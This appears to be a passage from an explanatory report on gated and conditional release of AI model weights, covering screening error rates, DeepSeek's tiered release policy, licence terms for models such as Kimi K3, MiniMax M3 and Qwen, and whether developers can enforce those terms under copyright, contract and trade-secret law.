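- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

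For the second tier, Özcan and colleagues point to dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health data, and the UK Biobank. Both check who their users are and hold them to security standards. Such standards would add to current practice, since neither Google's questions about AlphaFold 3 nor Hugging Face's default gate covers how applicants will store the files, so an honest researcher with a badly protected computer can pass both. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that running such a system takes continuing investment in staff, monitoring and infrastructure.

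Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds undefined and want government AI safety institutes to lead the work of setting them. Without common thresholds, one developer can withhold a model while another publishes something comparable. In their example from 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined measure of general capability. They note that this measure does not match Anthropic's tests for weapons risk, so the higher score does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous.

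DeepSeek's policy, published in December 2026, bases release decisions partly on how a model compares with other developers' models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will assess each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and place it in one of three tiers in each area.

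| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model used for comparison | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading models overall | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading models | The committee approves, and the analysis documents a sufficient margin of safety |

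DeepSeek's policy covers only public weights and the company's hosted service, with no tier for vetted recipients, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (roughly, "DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules: not every model can be open-sourced"). OpenAI, by contrast, gave a few research groups early access when it released GPT-2 in phases. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek discloses its systemic risk policy and sets red lines for open-sourcing models") reports that DeepSeek can pause a release, choose another version of the model or remove dangerous capabilities if the remaining risk is unacceptable. For an L2 model, it must also consider releasing the weights in phases.

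The tiers also depend on what other developers have released. A model that DeepSeek places in L2 today would fall into L1 once another firm published a stronger one. This makes sense if the concern is marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. But if every developer used the same rule, each release could make the next one easier to justify, and the total risk could keep growing.

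DeepSeek tests models without its hosted service's filters because those filters do not come with the weights, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (roughly, "DeepSeek publishes an AI risk policy, and its strongest models face stricter review before open-sourcing"). DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own teams, and can invite outside experts. 刘 doubts that voluntary commitments like these will always hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

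### How many mistakes will screening make?

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a model and 10 of them are malicious. A check that catches 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones would stop nine malicious applicants, admit one, and turn away about 500 honest ones. About 98% of the people refused would be honest, even though the check is fairly accurate, because honest applicants outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1.

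The developer could let everyone it refused appeal. Suppose the appeal admits 90% of the honest applicants but also 10% of the malicious ones. Alternatively, the developer could use a stricter check that catches 99% of malicious applicants but refuses 20% of honest ones. The table gives the average results of each approach and the chance that at least one malicious applicant gets in, assuming the check catches or misses each of them independently.

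| Screening | Malicious applicants admitted | Chance of admitting at least one | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Basic check | 1 | 65% | 500 |
| Basic check with appeal | 1.9 | 88% | 50 |
| Stricter check | 0.1 | 10% | 1,998 |

The harm from admitting a malicious applicant depends on what they would do with the weights. If each one would misuse the model privately, the total harm depends on how many get in, and the basic check prevents 90% of it. If each would instead post the weights online, the first to get in could do most of the damage alone. The chance of admitting at least one matters more in that case, and the basic check lowers it only from 100% to 65%. A check would have to catch about 99.5% of malicious applicants to bring that chance below 5%.

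For a dangerous model, wrongly admitting someone is usually worse than wrongly refusing them, because the developer can reverse a refusal later but can't take back the weights. But refusals also cost honest applicants money. Suppose each one turned away loses $2,000, like the small laboratory in the earlier pricing example. Moving from the basic check to the stricter one would turn away about 1,500 more honest applicants, at a cost of roughly $3 million, and would stop 0.9 more malicious ones on average. The stricter check would therefore be worthwhile only if each malicious admission caused more than about $3.3 million of harm. That might be true of a model that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack, but it may well not be true of one that outlines objects in photographs. If it isn't, the developer would do better with a looser check or none at all.

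A check is unlikely to work equally well on all applicants. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time they are willing to spend. Application forms like Google's collect little information about these, and an attacker with plenty of all six can probably obtain a genuine university affiliation. Suppose nine of ten malicious applicants are amateurs using invented institutions and the tenth works for a government weapons programme. A check that stopped only the amateurs would catch 90% of the malicious applicants but miss the one most able to cause harm.

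Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who applied under seven identities would have a 52% chance of getting access. Hugging Face's ban on repeat requests after a rejection makes this harder, but a person can get around it by opening another account. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a reviewer might recognise a repeated story and an attacker could learn from each rejection.

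Developers would struggle to measure these error rates. Malicious recipients have good reason to hide their intentions, and a developer that never reviews its refusals won't find out how many honest applicants it turned away.

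## What do the licences demand of those who are let in?

A recipient can run the weights out of the developer's sight, so the developer has to set its rules in advance, in the licence. Many licences from 2026 build on the MIT licence, a short text that lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on software as long as each copy keeps the copyright notice and the licence text. Willison notes that DeepSeek uses the standard MIT licence for its V4 models. Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu reused much of the MIT wording for their largest models and added their own conditions.

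Google and Meta, by contrast, both switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in 2026, according to Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. Their older custom terms still apply to the Gemma and Llama models released under them.

### Passing the weights on

The limit on redistribution matters most in a gated release, because without it the first recipient could lawfully publish the weights. Google lets recipients of AlphaFold 3 share the weights only within their organisation. A developer that offers its weights to everyone does not need such a limit. Moonshot, for example, lets holders of Kimi K3 "distribute, sublicense, and/or sell copies".

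A gated licence needs a flow-down clause, which requires recipients to impose the same terms on anyone to whom they pass the model or a derivative. Otherwise a company could try to avoid the conditions by getting its copy from another user. The mildest version, in the licences for Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, requires only that the licence text stay with every copy. Another MiniMax licence requires distributors to "provide a copy of this Agreement" with the files. Google's older Gemma terms are stricter and require a distributor to write Google's use restrictions into its own contract with the next recipient.

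A flow-down clause can also allow new terms. ScanCode LicenseDB, an online collection of licence texts, includes an early Qwen licence that let people set "additional or different license terms" for their own modifications. They still had to comply with Alibaba's terms for the rest.

### Limits on purpose, commerce and place

MiniMax bars M3 users from exploiting minors, spreading falsehoods with intent to cause harm, promoting discrimination or supporting "any military purpose". They also may not "allow others to use" the model in these ways, so a company that hosts M3 must also consider how its customers use it. An early GLM licence in ScanCode LicenseDB prohibited use for "commercial, military, or illegal purposes", along with acts that might undermine China's national security.

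Moonshot has no such list for Kimi K3. Its licence requires only that people use the model lawfully, which they already had to do. A lawful military project could therefore use K3 but not M3.

Limits on commercial use depend on how the developer defines "commercial". MiniMax's definition covers any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". That includes selling a product that relies on M3 and using an API to support a company's "operations", so a shop that answers customers' emails with M3 probably counts. Huxiu reports that some developers found the definition vague.

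Developers also restrict use by location. A clause in MiniMax's H3 licence, quoted in Shinku's *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, lists four "Excluded Territories". Meta did not license the image-reading models in Llama 3.2 to people living in the European Union or companies based there.

### Credit and rival models

Attribution clauses make users advertise the model. MiniMax requires every commercial user, however small, to display "Built with MiniMax M3" on a website, interface or similar page. The other MiniMax licence also requires anyone who distributes a model built with its materials to start that model's name with "MiniMax". Meta has a similar rule for Llama. Later users can then see from the name where a derivative came from, if its maker complies.

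Some developers forbid recipients from using a model to build a competitor. Google bars the use of AlphaFold 3 to train similar structure-prediction models. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 banned using the models or their output to improve other large language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this but asked for "Llama" in the new model's name.

The Kimi K3 licence has no such ban, so someone who downloads the model may train a rival with it. But customers who pay for hosted access to Kimi models on Databricks, a data and AI platform, may not use the models or their output to build or improve anything "that competes with the Kimi Models".

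### Termination and audit

Databricks can "immediately suspend or terminate" access if it reasonably suspects a breach, and it can enforce this because the model runs on its own service. Once weights have been downloaded, the licensor has to rely on the recipient to comply with a termination clause. Under Meta's Llama licences, Meta may end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Google's older Gemma terms impose a similar duty. They also reserve a right to restrict use remotely, but this is of little help against a copy on a private computer.

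The licences for Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 contain no termination clause and no duty to delete. They grant permission "subject to the following conditions", so courts would have to decide how a breach affects that permission.

Neither licence lets the developer inspect a user's accounts or servers. This is a weakness when obligations depend on revenue, because many private companies do not publish theirs. MiniMax asks smaller commercial users to send it a single email, which gives it a list of companies that admit to using M3, but a company that wants to avoid the rules can choose not to send one.

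### The Kimi K3 licence, clause by clause

The licence published with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* first allows anyone to run, fine-tune, copy and sell the model for free, including its weights, code and documentation. Users must keep the notices and obey the law. Three further clauses set conditions that depend on size.

The main condition applies to companies that offer "Model as a Service", which means giving third parties access to a language model's inference or fine-tuning. A service counts only if the customer can exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A company that sells API access clearly qualifies, because its customers write their own prompts and choose their own settings.

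Moonshot leaves out end-user products whose model is "solely embedded within specific features or harnesses" (a harness is the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions). A tax program with a button for summarising receipts would fall outside the definition. A general chatbot is harder to place, because it is an end-user product but its users can type whatever they like. Moonshot also exempts companies that only relay requests to models that others host. OpenRouter appears to be one of these. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, it was offering K3 from seven providers on the day the weights came out.

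A model-as-a-service operator needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, whether or not that revenue comes from K3. The operator must sign before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose", which covers more than selling access to the model. For example, if a retail group owns a small cloud business that sells access only to DeepSeek's models, on a plain reading the group would need Moonshot's agreement before it put K3 into its shopping app.

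The 12 months need not match a calendar year. A company with these half-yearly revenues would earn $17 million in each calendar year but still exceed the threshold:

| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| January to June 2027 | $6 million |
| July to December 2027 | $11 million |
| January to June 2028 | $11 million |
| July to December 2028 | $6 million |

A company that earns $22 million from July 2027 to June 2028 needs an agreement. Moonshot doesn't say whether the duty ends if revenue later falls, or define "affiliates". A start-up with $2 million in revenue would presumably pass the threshold on the day a large company bought it, but it is less clear whether it would if a large company owned only a quarter of its shares.

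A separate duty applies to large products, whatever business their owner is in. If a commercial product that uses K3 has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its interface must prominently display "Kimi K3". This $20 million threshold applies to one product's revenue in a month, equivalent to $240 million a year, while the $20 million threshold for the agreement applies to the whole group's revenue over 12 months.

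Internal use is exempt from both duties. Moonshot counts use as internal only if no third party gets access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities. An engineer at Amazon could use K3 to search internal documents, but the exemption would not seem to cover publishing advertisements K3 wrote, because the public would receive the output. A company can also avoid both duties by using K3 through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners".

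Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the model's size and training but not its licence terms. Moonshot changed its terms between K2 and K3, so a company cannot assume that the K3 terms also apply to K3.1 Pro.

### A $19 million start-up and a giant cloud firm

Huxiu compares two companies under the K3 licence. A start-up that earns $19 million a year, all from selling access to models, needs no agreement. A cloud firm with annual revenue of $10 billion that has just begun to offer K3 may need one immediately, even if it has not yet earned anything from the model. The need for an agreement therefore depends on the seller's size and line of business, not on how much it gains from K3.

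The same two companies would fare differently under other licences. The table assumes the start-up sells only the licensed model. It leaves out copyright notices and rules against misuse, which apply to companies of any size.

| Model | Start-up with $19 million in revenue | Giant cloud firm that has just begun to sell the model |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No further duty | Separate agreement |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No further duty | Separate licence |
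| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Separate licence | Separate licence |
| MiniMax M3 | Credit and a one-time notice | Credit and a one-time notice, until the service earns over $20 million a year |
| GLM-5.3 | No further duty | Security review, if the group earns over $10 billion |
| Llama 3.1 | Credit | Credit, and Meta's permission if the group had over 700 million monthly users at release |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | No further duty | No further duty |

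MiniMax's threshold is the same figure as Moonshot's, but it applies to the yearly revenue of the "products and services" that use M3, so a giant company can use M3 in a product that earns little without asking permission. But the company might need authorisation immediately if it added M3 to an office suite that already earned billions, because the licence does not separate the model's contribution from the rest of the product's revenue. MiniMax also gives no exemption for internal use.

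Alibaba's threshold for Qwen3.8-Max is $50 million over any 12 consecutive months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. It applies to model-as-a-service businesses and to "AI work assistants". Huxiu says these are mainly coding and office tools, and that the licence gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Translation and shopping tools are exempt. Alibaba is therefore protecting its applications as well as its hosted model, while leaving other developers free to build products it does not sell.

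Alibaba used three different licences within two weeks. Qwen dates the release of the Max weights to 12 August and the release of the 27-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, to 14 August. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next followed on 26 August under the Qwen Community License. This requires any company that "conducts a Model as a Service or AI Work Assistant business" to get a separate licence before commercial use, whatever its revenue. Even a two-person start-up would need permission to sell access to Flash-Next, though it could sell access to the Max model without it.

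Zhipu, known internationally as Z.AI, sets a threshold for GLM-5.3 that is 500 times Moonshot's. A model-as-a-service operator whose group earns more than $10 billion in 12 months "must pass Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use. noze's *GLM-5.3*, which examines the licence file, finds the same two exclusions as in the K3 licence, for embedded features and for relaying requests. It concludes that the licence works like the MIT licence for an ordinary European company.

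The purpose of Zhipu's review is unclear. The clause that Brand and Lambert quote mentions no fee, and Zhipu may "reasonably" decide what the review covers. As a safety measure it would be oddly targeted, because neither a small host with weak security nor an individual planning a cyberattack needs a review. It could still reach many users, since the largest cloud firms have the most customers. It would also give Zhipu a reason to talk to those firms before they sell its model. Brand and Lambert point out that the English text leaves "affiliates" undefined, while the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines.

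Meta's threshold for Llama 3.1 is based on a company's users in the month before the model's release, so a company that passes 700 million users later does not need permission for that version. Moonshot's test, by contrast, applies to start-ups that grow with the model's help.

### Charging different users different prices

Moonshot practises price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices for the same thing. Most users pay nothing, while large operators negotiate a price. Moonshot uses a company's revenue to judge what it can pay, and treats its type of business as a sign of competition, because a cloud firm selling K3 may take customers from Moonshot's own API.

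Other software companies have done something similar. Huxiu notes that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have changed their licences since 2018 because cloud firms were selling their free software as a service. Its comparison with Unreal Engine, a toolkit for making video games, is closer in some ways. Game studios use the toolkit free until a game's revenue passes a threshold, and then pay a share. But that charge depends on what the game earns, so it is more like MiniMax's test than Moonshot's.

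Alibaba also offers different versions of Qwen3.8-Max, and the downloadable one lacks image input and the million-token context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Customers who need those features have a reason to pay for Alibaba's hosted service even if the licence would let them run the weights for free.

A threshold can penalise growth. Suppose the start-up with $19 million in revenue grows to $21 million and then has to give Moonshot 30% of everything it earns from K3. It would keep $14.7 million, and would need about $27 million in revenue to keep $19 million again. Moonshot could avoid this by charging only on revenue above the threshold, as an income tax does. The licence sets no price, so each host has to negotiate one, and a small host has less bargaining power than Microsoft.

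Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the K3 threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. SiliconFlow, with $7.7 million in revenue, is an exception. If most sellers are above the threshold, the licence does little to distinguish between them, and the main differences in what Moonshot charges them will come from the private agreements.

### Moonshot's revenue-sharing talks

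Moonshot was seeking a revenue share of up to 30% from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the same terms it had outlined for other major customers, according to sources cited in Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, and the IT company Chinasoft International had announced one without disclosing the split. Alibaba was also seeking such agreements for its new model.

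A host that pays under one of these agreements may get other benefits as well as permission to use the model. According to Huxiu, DigitalOcean's chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot that includes help with deployment and early access to the next model. Those benefits give a host a reason to sign even if it doubts that Moonshot could enforce the licence.

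The talks with the large cloud firms had not settled how to split the revenue, what data Moonshot could see or how to audit token use. Providers usually bill by the number of tokens a customer sends and receives. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* explains that the cloud firm would both count the tokens and pay a share based on that count, so it would gain from undercounting.

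Small reporting errors could be expensive. Willison gives K3's usual price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a cloud firm that sold 3 trillion input tokens and 1 trillion output tokens in a month would earn $24 million, and Moonshot's 30% share would be $7.2 million. If the firm underreported its tokens by 5%, Moonshot would lose $360,000 that month. Discounts and subscriptions that bundle K3 with other services would make the revenue harder to calculate, even if both sides agreed on the token count.

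Moonshot could check the count against detailed logs, but these might expose customers' prompts to a Chinese company. The Next Web thinks data access is the provision most likely to decide the talks. An independent auditor who gave Moonshot only the totals could partly address the concern about prompts, though both sides would have to trust the auditor.

Requiring a contract also exposes Moonshot to American regulation. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that courts might treat a plain download of open weights as an exempt transfer of information. A signed agreement to share revenue is much more clearly a transaction the US government could prohibit. This is a practical risk for the talks because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American officials accuse the company of copying from an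 Anthropic model and obtaining Nvidia chips illegally. Reuters reports that Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation, or training on another model's output.

### Measuring how open the licences are

*Measuring the openness of AI foundation models* (Schrepel and Potts, 2025) compares the licences of 11 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and BLOOM. It assesses how well each licence supports an innovation commons, in which people share knowledge and build on one another's work. Each model is scored 0, 1 or 2 on 18 variables, divided into three groups of six, so the 11 models together can earn at most 132 points in each group.

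| Group | What it covers | Total | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Access to information, transparency, documentation | 64 of 132 | 48% |
| Implicit contracting | Rules for contributions, exit rights, protection against opportunism | 35 of 132 | 27% |
| Governance | Rights of access and use, a say in decisions, interoperability | 35 of 132 | 27% |

The models scored best on documentation, platforms for collaboration and the right to make derivative works. Their lowest scores included those for exit rights, participatory governance, maintenance costs and the sharing of credit or revenue. In a commons, exit rights let participants leave and continue the work elsewhere, for example by starting their own version. A developer can therefore publish good documentation while leaving users dependent on its decisions. A ranking based on technical openness alone might not show this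 dependence.

The totals are less informative about model weights, because at least four of the models (GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini Ultra and Midjourney V6) were available only as hosted services. Customers of a hosted service have no copy to take away, which may partly explain the low score on exit rights. The totals also count every variable equally, although a ban on derivatives could matter far more to a user than poor documentation. Schrepel and Potts published their evidence table, so other researchers can count some variables more heavily than others.

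Conditional licences would be hard to score on this scale. For a small start-up, the Kimi K3 licence is nearly as permissive as DeepSeek's, but a large cloud firm cannot sell the model without Moonshot's agreement. A single score for access and use would have to average the two positions or pick one.

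## Can a developer enforce the terms in court?

A developer probably has a good claim against a recipient that accepted its licence and then broke it. Its claim against a stranger who got the weights from somebody else is much weaker. Copyright would bind strangers but may not cover weights, contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and trade-secret law helps only while the weights stay secret.

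No court appears to have decided a developer's claim that someone broke a licence on model weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024) knew of no developer that had sued to enforce such terms when they wrote *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, and none seems to have done so by December 2026. Predictions therefore rest on cases about software, databases and websites, most of them American.

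Suppose an American developer gives its weights to a university free of charge, under a licence that forbids commercial use and sharing outside the university. A doctoral student there copies the weights and posts them on a public forum. A start-up that has never dealt with the developer or the university downloads them and sells a service built on the model. The developer would like compensation from the university or the student, but it mainly wants the start-up to stop.

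### Does copyright cover weights?

Copyright would give the developer its strongest claim, because it applies to anyone who copies a protected work. The start-up would infringe by downloading the files even if it had never seen the licence.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that American copyright covers weights, because copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist, because the user says what they want and the system determines how to produce it. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. The developer's staff choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets billions of numbers that nobody picks individually.

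Two courts in Washington, DC, have since upheld the Office's refusal to register works made solely by machines, and the Supreme Court had declined to hear a challenge as of March 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and copyright*. But the best-known case concerned an image made with Stephen Thaler's "Creativity Machine", as Penn Libraries explains. A team that spends months adjusting a model's training could argue that it contributed much more than Thaler did.

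Even with a human author, weights might not qualify for copyright protection because they are functional. American copyright law excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights specify how a computer turns an input into an output.

The best counterargument is an analogy to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. A program called a compiler generates it automatically and almost nobody can read it, yet copying it infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas weights are not translated from any human-written text. The difference is real, but a court could still decide that the developer's choices of data and training method were creative enough for copyright to protect the weights.

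A developer could try to claim copyright in something close to the weights:

- It could claim the training data as a creative selection, but developers mostly gather this data automatically and do not own the individual works.
- It probably owns the software supplied for running the model, but the start-up can use other software.
- It could train the model to memorise a text that it owns, then argue that every copy of the weights contains that text. Henderson and Lemley think developers would avoid this argument, because authors who sue them already argue that models contain copies of their books.

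Most court rulings about weights concern copyright in other people's works. Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* reports that an American judge rejected the claim that the LLaMA models are themselves infringing versions of the plaintiffs' books. The UK High Court likewise decided that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, according to IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies*. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026), however, warns companies that a model file can itself carry copyright risk, based on a preliminary ruling in Munich on 31 July 2026 in a case against the music generator Suno.

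None of these rulings gives a developer copyright in its own weights. If a court found that a model contained copies of songs, the songs' owners might have a claim against the start-up, but the developer would gain nothing. In September 2026, RedMonk still described copyright in weights as unsettled, and noted that open-source licences based on copyright can't be used if copyright doesn't apply to weights.

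### Protection under Chinese and European law

The closest ruling on copied weights comes from China. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model to turn users' photos and videos into cartoons, and Yiruike later offered a similar effect in its B612 app. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models' architecture and some of their internal data nearly identical, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a ruling for Douyin under China's law against unfair competition, but not under copyright law, as National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports.

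Douyin won its case against Yiruike without a contract between them. The court relied on Douyin's investment in the model, the business advantage Douyin had gained from it, and Yiruike's unauthorised use of the architecture and parameters. A developer could make the same argument against the start-up if it operated in China. The argument would be harder to make against the student, who posted the files without selling anything or competing with the developer.

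The European Union has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment to make. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* gives arguments for and against applying it to model weights. Someone can look up an individual number in a weights file, but that number means nothing to a person by itself, and the file may lack the systematic arrangement that a database needs. But the EU's top court has accepted a topographical map as a database. If the right covered weights, it would bind people who never agreed to the licence, as copyright does. It is open only to makers based in the EU, so Mistral might benefit but Meta and Moonshot would not.

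### What software licences achieved

Developers expect their licences to work because of two American cases. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and sold access to its listings online. The licence in the box allowed only non-commercial use. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced that limit even though copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a "simple two-party contract" differs from copyright because it binds only its parties rather than everyone.

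ProCD charged businesses more than consumers, and its licence stopped businesses from buying the cheaper version. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 serves a similar purpose. The *ProCD* decision would also help a developer defend a non-commercial licence, such as Google's for AlphaFold 3, at least against people who accepted it.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software for model railways. Robert Jacobsen's licence required anyone who distributed changed versions to give credit and describe the changes. A company copied some of the files and did neither. The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, held that these terms were conditions on the permission to copy. A user who broke them was therefore infringing copyright as well as breaking a promise, and the owner could seek a court order even though the software cost nothing.

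The conditional wording of the Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 licences seems designed for this approach. But courts do not treat every term as a condition. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit required a link between the term and one of the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to copy. A ban on redistributing weights has that link, but a ban on military use may not.

Both points depend on copyright. *Jacobsen* is of little help to a developer if copyright does not protect its weights, because a user who breaks the licence does not need the developer's permission to copy them. The developer would then have to rely on contract law, where *ProCD* is the better precedent.

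### Did the recipient agree?

A gate gives the developer a record of who accepted the licence, which is good evidence that a contract exists. American courts generally enforce website terms on weaker evidence of acceptance, as long as visitors had reasonable notice of the terms. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta and Stability AI make users click to accept the terms on their official download pages, but that people often repost models with the terms changed or missing.

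A conditional licence on a public download is harder to enforce this way, because a user may never have clicked to accept it. A large cloud firm that has discussed the licence with Moonshot could hardly deny knowing about it, but a small host that copied the files from another website might be able to.

The developer must also show who agreed to the terms. If a researcher at the university filled in the form, the university could argue that the researcher had no authority to sign on its behalf. A student who had to apply personally, as at the University of Hong Kong, has accepted the developer's terms, but one who filled in only the university's own form, as at York, may have no contract with the developer.

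### Can copyright law override the contract?

A court may not enforce the terms even if the user agreed to them, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims, a rule called preemption. Henderson and Lemley argue that preemption could defeat many AI licences, because a company should not be able to use a web form to restrict copying that Congress chose to leave free. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) similarly describes AI contracts as a "workaround" for controlling what systems learn.

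Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. Under *ProCD*, a contract almost always survives. But in *Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that this was effectively a copyright claim. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, ruled that X, formerly Twitter, could not use its terms to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts.

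Henderson and Lemley conclude that courts are more likely to enforce some licence terms than others. Bans on training a rival model are the most vulnerable, because they control copying and restrict competition. A court could also refuse to enforce them on competition grounds. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds*, an appeals court found that a software company had misused its copyright by making customers promise not to develop competing software for 99 years. A limit to non-commercial use would probably survive where courts follow *ProCD*, but might fail in the Second Circuit. Bans on harmful uses such as impersonation have a better chance, because they protect people's safety or privacy.

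This argument is weaker against a vetted release than against the public websites in *Genius* and the X case. Alsup distinguished mass terms from an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A university that applies for access, and perhaps has its lawyers read the licence, is closer to that description than an ordinary social media user. The university still can't negotiate the terms, so a court might not accept the comparison. Henderson and Lemley themselves acknowledge that some terms may bind a user who actually agreed to them, especially in the Seventh Circuit.

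Developers can also take some encouragement from a case in which programmers accused the companies behind an AI code generator of breaking open-source licences. The judge dismissed the programmers' claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) but let their contract claims continue, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*. This was an early ruling, so it shows only that such a claim can get past the first stage.

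### What has the developer lost?

A developer that proves a breach must usually also show how much the breach cost it. This is easiest when the licence protects revenue. If a cloud firm sold access to Kimi K3 without the required agreement, Moonshot could claim the share of revenue that other hosts pay it, provided the court accepted that share as the normal price.

The university in the example paid nothing, so the developer lost no fee when the university broke the licence. The developer could cite customers who left its hosted service for the start-up, but it would have to prove why they left. If someone used the leaked model to commit fraud, the victims would bear most of the loss, and the developer could not claim that loss. Damages are therefore least useful for enforcing the terms meant to prevent misuse.

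A licence can set the compensation in advance, although American courts reject a figure far above any likely loss. The developer could instead ask the court to order the university to stop using the weights and delete them. The university would probably obey, but the order would not remove the copies on the forum.

Copyright would make enforcement easier, because American law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement without proving a loss. An American developer must normally apply to register its work before it can sue, and the Copyright Office might refuse to register weights because they lack a human author.

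### Can hundreds of people share a trade secret?

American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on a developer's own servers can easily qualify. The owner can share the secret without losing this protection, provided the recipients have a duty to keep it confidential.

Whether shared weights remain a trade secret depends less on how many people receive them than on what each recipient has promised. Meta gave 668 entities access to OPT-175B, and a model shared that widely could remain secret if every recipient had to protect it. But a promise to use weights only for research does not oblige the recipient to keep them secret. A careful developer would state that the weights are confidential, set security rules and check that recipients follow them. A click-through gate that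 admits almost anyone would make a trade-secret claim hard to sustain, and publishing the weights openly would end it. Henderson and Lemley similarly argue that a trade-secret claim over content a company shares with the world at large would depend on an enforceable contract requiring secrecy.

Trade-secret law can apply to people who never signed the licence. Someone who obtains a secret is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it came from a person who broke a duty of confidence. If a start-up downloaded the files an hour after a post titled "leaked weights" appeared, the developer would have a reasonable claim against it.

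The trade secret claim weakens as the files spread. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an order barring a man from posting a program for decrypting DVDs, because so many people already had it. A company that found the weights on dozens of websites a year after the leak could argue that no secret remained. The student would still be liable for the original disclosure, but probably could not pay for the loss.

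Trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it), so it may not stop someone from training a similar model on the original's answers.

### From the university to the start-up

| Ground | University | Student | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, if it covers weights | Only if the university copied or shared them outside the licence | Yes, for copying and posting them | Yes, even if it did not know about the leak |
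| Contract | Yes, if it broke a duty it had accepted | Only if the student accepted the developer's terms | No |
| Trade secret | Yes, if it broke a duty of secrecy | Yes, if the student had a duty of secrecy | Only if it had reason to know of the breach and the weights were still secret |

The developer has the most grounds for suing the student, but the start-up is the one making money from the model. If copyright does not cover weights and these weights are no longer secret, the start-up may owe the developer nothing under American law because, as Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't."

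A flow-down clause does not solve this problem, because it obliges the university to pass the terms on but can't make the start-up accept them. The student posted the weights without any licence, so the start-up had nothing to agree to. The developer could accuse the start-up of interfering with its contract, but the breach had already happened, so the start-up did not cause it. The start-up would be in a worse position if it had paid the student to leak the files.

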